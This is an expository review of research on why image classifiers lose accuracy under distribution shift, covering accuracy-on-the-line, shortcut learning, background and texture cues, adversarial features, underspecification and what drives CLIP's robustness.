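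Each step in accuracy between models equals the size of one layer. If a new distribution changes the two 10% layers by about the same factor, the steps stay equal and the three models stay on a line. If instead the layers become 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line between the other two. The explanation therefore requires similar models and a moderate shift.

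For similarity, Mania and Sra measure how often the weaker of two models is right and the stronger one wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models this never reached 9% of pictures, and for 76% of pairs it was below 5%. For the size of the shift, they take every set of three models and every pattern of right and wrong answers that could move the models off a line, 274,560 cases in all. Let p be the share of ImageNet pictures that produce a given pattern and q the share of ImageNetV2 pictures that do. In every case

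0.69p − 0.005 ≤ q ≤ 1.38p + 0.008

A shift of this size doesn't by itself guarantee that the models' accuracies will fall on a line. If three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% made independent mistakes, such a shift could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle model about 16 points below the line through the other two. If each model instead correctly classified every image that the less accurate ones did, the middle model could be at most 5.5 points off the line.

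Real models are not perfectly layered, and allowing for that raises the limit to 8.4 points, or 4.2 with the line in the best position. The ImageNet models lie closer to their probit line than that. The guarantee is much weaker for CIFAR-10, even though the trend there is just as tight. Mania and Sra's account is therefore a plausible partial explanation, but it does not explain why the models are so similar. They guess that CLIP can deviate from the line because it makes different mistakes from the other models.

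Miller and colleagues offer a model that also explains the probit scale. Each picture is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A classifier that draws a flat boundary with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Now let the shift move the centre μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to cσ. Substituting these values gives

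Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term shrinks roughly like 1/√d and the models fall on a line with slope a/c. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 81.5% and one with 70% drops to 64.3%. Nobody has tuned these classifiers to a test set, so regular drops can occur without test-set overfitting.

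Under the same model, the line should fit poorly when added noise varies in different directions from the data, which may explain some exceptions. Ordinary random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

### Where the trend reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that a better benchmark score does not always help elsewhere. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data and from ten random starts. For most of the ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals seen in training and lowered it on the new hospital.

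The decline was easier to see in another 24,000 classifiers, which Teney and colleagues had trained to rely on different features from one another. As accuracy at the old hospitals increased across these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. They write that past the peak a model "overfits to ID data" (in-distribution data, here from the old hospitals). This is overfitting only in the loose sense, because accuracy on unseen samples from the old hospitals was still rising.

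The researchers found inverse patterns, with accuracy outside the benchmark falling as benchmark accuracy rose, to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies could have missed these patterns by comparing different architectures at the end of training instead of following each model through training. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the decline disappeared and the dots formed a vertical band.

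Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, link the reversal to memorising. They used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, gave wrong labels to about half the training images, and trained more than 400 networks.

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without added errors | Perfect | Positive |
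| With added errors | Perfect | Negative |
| With added errors | Imperfect | Positive but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details of the picture that have nothing to do with the object. On fresh pictures from the same distribution, the effects of many such details tend to cancel out. A shift can push them all in the same direction. For a linear classifier that uses m irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the shift flips a correct answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

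Γ = m(τg − C/m)² / (2s²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, g measures how strongly the shift opposes those weights, s is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest margin on a correct answer. More irrelevant features make a flip more likely. In their simulations, more training data with the same share of wrong labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

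Benign overfitting may be harmless only for pictures from the training distribution. In these experiments, overfitting the training set did cause an OOD failure, but only when combined with wrong labels and a misleading cue. ImageNet's training labels probably contain errors, as its validation labels do, yet among models trained on them, higher accuracy on the benchmark still goes with higher accuracy outside it. The satellite experiment used far more label errors.

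### Can these test sets expose shortcuts?

Researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the benchmarks could not have revealed such shortcuts. A shortcut lowers out-of-distribution accuracy only if the shift weakens the misleading correlation enough. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a reliable test must either reverse that correlation or make it much noisier.

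The tank legend shows why. Suppose one network classifies pictures only by brightness and is right on 95% of the original pictures and 85% of the new ones, while another classifies by shape and is right on 80% of either set. The brightness network is more accurate on both sets, so a plot of the two would show accuracy on the line, even though the more accurate network has never learned what a tank looks like. The order would reverse only if the brightness network were right on fewer than 80% of the new pictures.

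Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a well-designed test of shortcuts should not show a strong positive correlation, but most of the leading benchmarks they examined do. They recommend looking for events that change a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. Their criticism of these benchmarks as tests of shortcuts doesn't make ImageNetV2 a worse test of test-set overfitting, for which a small shift is an advantage.

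*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports the distinction between strong and subtle shifts. It argues that methods for removing shortcuts are better suited to datasets with a simple cue that changes sharply, such as coloured digits, than to datasets with many subtle changes. With 500 training examples of coloured digits, ordinary training reached 69.0% OOD accuracy, against 82.0% for a reference model that used grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. More data can therefore reduce the harm from a shortcut, whereas it lowered OOD accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with wrong labels.

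Averaging can also hide groups of pictures within a single test set on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches an OOD test set for such groups. It chooses the pictures using some models, and the researchers check the result on others. In a set of wildlife photographs from an unfamiliar camera, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.89 across all pictures but −0.77 for a selected group of up to 1,000, about 16% of the set. Many of the selected pictures showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while those left out included centred bobcats in daylight.

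For chest X-rays, the correlation fell from 0.86 on the whole set to −0.60 on a selected 77% of it. It stayed strongly positive on random selections and was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, so neither small samples nor difficulty explains the reversal. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep. For overall accuracy to rise while accuracy on 77% of the X-rays falls, the gains on the other 23% must be more than three times as steep as the losses. The losses may therefore be small for any one model. The size of the selected group varied widely, and in a set of sketches the program found a clearly negative trend for only 250 of 3,929 pictures. The search did not include ImageNet, so it is unknown whether ImageNetV2 contains a similar group.

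## Experiments on the image cues that classifiers use

Trends across many models show how much accuracy classifiers lose on new pictures, but not which parts of a picture their answers depend on. To find out, researchers edit pictures so that cues that usually occur together, such as a fish and water, indicate different labels.

### Why fresh images from the same source do not expose a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups the rules a classifier could learn by which images they work on. An overfitting rule works on the training images but fails on new ones from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both but fails on images from a different distribution. The intended rule works on all three.

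"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer predicted the label. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. These rules give the same answers on all pictures of this kind, so testing on more of them could not show which rule the network had learned.

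In real datasets, a shortcut usually has exceptions. Suppose one rule classifies pictures by shape and another by background, and they disagree on 0.1% of the pictures in the original distribution. Their accuracies there can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a test set of 50,000 pictures contains only about 50 on which the rules disagree. On a new distribution where they disagree on half of the pictures, their accuracies can differ by as much as 50 points. Training may not remove the shortcut either, because a large network could memorise the roughly 1,200 exceptions in a set of 1.2 million pictures and keep using the background for the rest.

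Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. Fresh scans from the same hospitals showed the same tokens, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

### Swapping and removing backgrounds

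In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test pictures each. A program cut out the object in each picture and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. They call the difference in accuracy between these two versions the background gap. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap excludes most of the accuracy lost to the editing itself.

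| Test pictures | Weakest ImageNet network | Strongest ImageNet network | Strongest network trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 69.7% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Background gap | 13.6 points | 7.8 points | 13.0 points |
| Background only | 15.7% | 20.6% | 45.7% |

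The strongest ImageNet network lost 19.2 points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds. It lost 11.4 points when the backgrounds came from the correct class, so pasting itself accounted for more of the loss than misleading backgrounds did. Across the five ImageNet networks, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on random backgrounds than on backgrounds from the correct class. This gap was generally smaller for the more accurate networks, so progress on ImageNet probably did not come mainly from better use of backgrounds.

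Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks labelled 40% to 50% of new test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore predict labels throughout ImageNet's distribution, and a network that uses them has learned a real pattern in that distribution.

Two other results from the study are less alarming than they sound. The first is a worst case. The researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. They also estimate that classifiers need the background to correctly label about 35% of the pictures. But they counted any picture where the classifier failed once the object had been pasted onto another background, so some of the 35% must be due to the pasting.

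### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and four networks pictures in which an object's shape and texture matched different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the textures of another, and used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

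| Who or what classified the pictures | Share of answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These shares count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial fraction matched neither, so the table shows which cue was stronger when one of them decided the answer, but it gives little information about how often that happened.

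Texture also predicts the label in new ImageNet pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals. This type of network can evidently learn to use shape, but training on the original ImageNet does little to encourage it.

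Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran a similar test with less clear results. They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples, and used the network VGG-19 to classify them among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its top label matched the shape for 5 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. For instance, it classified an airplane with otter fur as a hatchet. VGG-19 assigned a higher probability to the shape's label than to the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

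The two studies' results differ partly because picking one of 1,000 classes is harder than picking one of 16, and because Geirhos and colleagues selected source pictures that the networks already recognised. Texture bias also seems too simple a description. In a later experiment, reported in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker and colleagues took silhouettes that the networks could classify and rearranged their parts, which disrupted the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels. Small changes along the outline made the networks misclassify the silhouettes but had little effect on people.

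Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have no access to an object's overall shape. The scrambled silhouettes support this better than their other tests do. VGG-19's and AlexNet's first choices were wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, but such pictures differ from ImageNet's photographs in many ways besides missing texture. Newer models are much better at recognising objects without their usual surfaces, as the best scores on ImageNet-Sketch show.

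### Objects pasted into unrelated scenes

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. They tested object detectors trained on COCO, not ImageNet classifiers. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book, and label a chair as a couch.

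To see how common such effects were, they moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. They counted a position as affected if the detector's boxes around the original objects overlapped their earlier positions by less than half on average, or had changed label to the same extent. This happened at 20.6% of positions. The share fell to 4.5% when they kept only positions where the pasted object covered no other objects, so much of the effect came from the pasted object hiding others.

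The unusual combination of objects is only one possible cause of these errors. Pasted objects also have unnaturally sharp edges, and when a detector discards overlapping boxes, a small change to one object's detection can affect the next. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found errors when they copied an object to another place in the same picture. In one case, the detector labelled a copied cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television. Their experiment is good evidence that pixels outside an object can change its label, but not that elephants are hard to recognise indoors.

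Gairola and colleagues found, using unusual combinations of objects, that more recent models are still sensitive to context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports in its subtitle that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance. Its controls show objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds. These are useful because a neutral background only removes helpful context, whereas an unrelated scene may also add misleading context.

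### Pixels that mean nothing to people

People can see and name backgrounds and textures. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers can also classify images confidently from scattered pixels in which people see nothing recognizable. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they repeatedly removed the pixel that the network's confidence depended on least, until only 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels. They then trained new networks on only these remaining pixels.

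| Network | Trained and tested on full pictures | Trained and tested on the selected 5% | Trained and tested on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people classified the selected pixels correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Comparing them with the new networks is somewhat unfair, because the networks had 50,000 training pictures and the people had none.

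On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of a picture's pixels to classify it with at least 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the border, outside the object. In a picture of a traffic light they were in the sky, and in one of a pizza they were mostly on the plate and table. A new Inception v3 trained on 10% of each picture's pixels labelled 71.4% of the validation images correctly, about 6 points less than with full pictures.

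Training-set overfitting alone can't explain these results. If the selected pixels had been quirks of individual training pictures, a new network could have memorised them but would have done no better than chance on the test pictures. Carter and colleagues distinguish their finding from overfitting for the same reason.

But the original network saw the whole test picture before the pixels were selected, and the selection depended on the label it predicted. A new network could learn to infer that label from which pixels were kept. This may be why the new networks were about as accurate as the originals. The random pixels avoid this problem because no network chose them, and they still allowed about 50% accuracy. Some of that accuracy probably comes from colour, since a few blue pixels make an airplane or a ship more likely than a frog.

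### Patterns too faint to see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks also learn from patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is a picture altered to make a network mislabel it, but so slightly that people notice no difference. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the label, whereas a common view was that they exploit chance patterns in the training sample.

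They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the distribution. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most harmful small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

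A feature can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose every other pixel in pictures of cats were one shade brighter than its neighbours. This pattern would identify cats in any new picture from the same source, but a change too small to see could erase or reverse it.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, picked a new label for it, and altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

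| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal test pictures from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new networks were instead more than four times as accurate as random guessing. They can only have learned this from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also be present in normal test pictures, because accidents of the training sample would not have helped there.

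In the version with random labels, visible features may have contributed a little. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that the alterations leak a small amount of visible information about the new label. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Even if that explains most adversarial examples, the networks trained on altered pictures still learned something that also worked on normal ones.

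Both experiments used test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. They therefore show that the patterns are regular within CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not whether the patterns come from the objects themselves or from how people collected and processed the photographs. Only patterns that come from collection and processing are likely to disappear in other datasets.

### The same training with a different random seed

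If several rules fit the training pictures equally well, which one a network learns may depend partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million other pictures, and varied the seed only in the final round of training.

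| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, severely pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, severely altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, severely altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

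The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ImageNet. A copy's ImageNet accuracy also didn't reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged pictures. This is consistent with accuracy on the line, a pattern seen across models whose ImageNet accuracies differ by many points.

D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because the data and the benchmark score don't determine which of many equally accurate networks it produces. All the copies were about equally accurate on the benchmark, so their differences can't be due to different amounts of overfitting in the textbook sense. Carter and colleagues found something similar for individual pictures. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on its own selected pixels, but another that differed only in its random start was 25.8% accurate on the same pixels.

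But underspecification explains little of the average drop in accuracy. If the ObjectNet scores roughly follow a normal curve, the best of 50 copies should score about half a point above the average, or 26.4%. Even on pixelated pictures, the best copy would reach only about 25%, still 51 points below its ImageNet accuracy. All 50 copies show most of the loss, so its cause must be something they share, such as the training pictures, the type of network or the difficulty of the new pictures.

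D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a classifier needs a shortcut to get the best possible score on the original distribution. For example, in one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around growths they suspected were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would score lower on that set. With underspecification, a network that avoids the shortcut could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours that network.

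### Shortcuts as overfitting in the loose sense

Someone who uses "overfitting" loosely can accept all these results and still say that the networks overfit to ImageNet. The best argument for this usage treats each whole dataset as a single sample. ImageNet is one of many photograph collections that people could have assembled, so a classifier that depends on ImageNet's particular backgrounds has fitted the peculiarities of a sample of one. On this view, the proper held-out test is another dataset. This is a useful point, because 50,000 more pictures from the same source add very little evidence about other sources.

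Calling reliance on a cue overfitting also requires choosing a population of datasets, which nobody has done, and the answer depends on that choice. Water is a good clue to fish in most collections of photographs, but not in one taken at fish markets. Relying on water would therefore be overfitting with respect to the markets but ordinary learning with respect to most other collections.

The loose usage of "overfitting" also obscures how differently shortcuts and memorised quirks behave. A shortcut raises accuracy on new pictures from the same source, whereas a memorised quirk usually lowers it or at best leaves it unchanged. Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy therefore doesn't reveal a shortcut. There is also no obvious reason why techniques that discourage memorising would suppress a cue that thousands of pictures share. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*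 (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues found can't be dismissed as the noise of one training set, because they help to label new pictures even though people can't recognise them.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe shortcut learning as generalising in an unintended direction rather than failing to generalise. For example, standard networks confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar" even though they had never seen anything like it, presumably because they had learned to respond to curves or strings. They were applying a learned rule well outside the training data, which a network that had only memorised its training pictures could not do.

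## Experiments that change the training data

Swapping backgrounds and textures shows which cues a trained network uses, but researchers have to train networks on different pictures to find out whether the training data causes the loss of accuracy. If the distribution gap is the cause, a wider range of training pictures should help more than extra pictures similar to the original ones.

The experiments with random subsets of a training set already tested the effect of adding more pictures of the same kind. The extra pictures made networks more accurate but left them on the same line, with no gain in effective robustness. Testing the effect of variety requires a much broader training set, and CLIP is the best-known model trained on one.

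### How CLIP classifies pictures

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and computes a similarity score s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. The loss for picture i is

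−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

This term is small when the picture matches its own caption much better than it matches the other N − 1. A second term does the same for each caption and the N pictures. Losses that pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart are called contrastive.

To use CLIP as a classifier, researchers put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a phrase such as "a photo of a teapot" and feed the phrases to the text network. CLIP predicts the class whose phrase is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

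In OpenAI's 2021 announcement of CLIP, the largest version of the model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, CLIP scored 88.9% and ResNet-101 scored 37.7%.

Smaller versions of CLIP show a similar pattern. The table gives results from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues. LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million web images with captions.

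| Test set | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | Small CLIP, OpenAI's data | Small CLIP, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | 36.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6% | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5% | 31.4% | 21.6% |

OpenAI's small CLIP is 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but more accurate on four of the other five test sets. On the fifth, ImageNetV2, it scores lower than ResNet-101 but about 5 points above the 50.7% predicted by the probit line through AlexNet and the best network of 2018. ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage because it consists of pictures that a network similar to ResNet-101 got wrong.

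*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models beat standard ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts, but generally not on the paper's other tests.

### Captions, loss or pictures?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, the captions, the phrases used at test time and the contrastive loss. The experiments with random subsets had already made the number of pictures an unlikely cause.

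"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions separately from the effect of the pictures, using pictures that had both captions and ImageNet labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so the researchers retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training pictures. For 94% of these, the text contained the name of the class. They then trained some networks on the pictures and captions, as CLIP does, and others on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of network did about equally well on other test sets, and far worse than OpenAI's CLIP models.

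The best network trained on captions alone scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, less than 2 points above the 22.4% that the probit line predicts. Replacing its text network with the one OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions made it more accurate but no more robust. These models were weak, though, and a moderate gain in robustness would have been hard to see at 2.7% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

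A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, using a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the pictures alone to match altered copies of the same photograph. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust. Other researchers' contrastive methods produced little or no effective robustness when they used ImageNet's pictures instead.

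Some of the more than a hundred variations in the phrases used at test time raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. This gain is misleading, because random guessing can produce it too. A network on the ImageNetV2 line with 80% accuracy on the old test set has 68.7% on the new one. Replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers these scores to about 40% and 34.4%. The line predicts only 29.3% for a network at 40%, so the guesses add about 5 points of effective robustness. A model that misunderstands some class names could get a similar boost, which might explain part of CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2 but could hardly explain its 51-point lead on ImageNet-R.

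Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions help indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes. This finding supports the distribution gap as the explanation for the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show why web pictures help. Training on them might give a network more general features, or they might simply include pictures like those in the test sets.

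### Removing the pictures most like the test sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, 3.1% of that test set, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. The small CLIP trained on LAION-400M correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies, but only 35% of those with no similar picture in the training data. That difference alone doesn't show that the copies helped, because drawings that appear all over the web may also show objects that are easy to recognise.

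They therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. To save computing time, they started from a version of LAION without internal duplicates. They measured similarity with an existing CLIP model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, by taking the cosine of the angle between two pictures' lists. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. They also added ImageNet's training set to LAION so that both sources had the same closest matches.

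| Training data for CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million web pictures | 62.1% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 72.6% | 48.6% |
| The same plus ImageNet's training set | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| The combined set without 12.4 million similar pictures | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Removing the similar pictures lowered accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5 on ImageNet-R, but barely lowered it on ObjectNet. With only the pictures similar to ImageNet-Sketch removed, CLIP still scored 44.8% on that test, while a network trained on ImageNet alone with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The similar pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead. Similarity was measured with a CLIP model, so some close matches may have been missed, but a larger CLIP model gave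 much the same similarities.

The first two rows of the table also show that adding ImageNet's own training pictures raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, but didn't improve it on ObjectNet. The drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet grew from 17 points to 25, almost entirely because the ImageNet score rose. The added pictures helped the model classify images collected the way ImageNet's were, but not household objects at odd angles. This is a clear case of overfitting in the loose sense. Memorised test images can't be the main reason the ImageNet score rose, because ImageNetV2 gained nearly as much.

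### Training on photographs alone

Deleting the training images closest to a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats, and even many other sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed drawings and paintings altogether in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether a picture kept its fine texture. They then used most of these pictures to train programs to sort the rest of the collection. Accepting only pictures that passed thresholds strict enough for about 98% to be sorted correctly, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

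They then trained small CLIP models on equally large training sets with and without renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since ImageNet-R, for example, contained some natural images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| 57 million training pictures | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
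| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. The training sets were the same size, so the gain came from their content. Adding more natural images did not close the gap. With 4 million to 57 million training images, models trained only on natural images were only about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on a random selection of the same size.

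An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, so the networks did learn something about drawings from the photographs. Networks that had trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But the transfer is weak, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 removal, more than ten million, were renditions. CLIP could learn from these what drawings are like and recognise a test sketch without having seen a close match. It generalises well to new drawings after seeing millions of others, but poorly after seeing almost none. It may also be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, but neither experiment tested this,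 because neither removed the sketches of only one kind of object.

The word "illusion" fits renditions better than unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data. Close matches in the training data don't seem to explain this robustness either. The 2023 study found no near-copies of ObjectNet pictures in LAION-400M, whose closest matches to ObjectNet were about as similar as ImageNet's.

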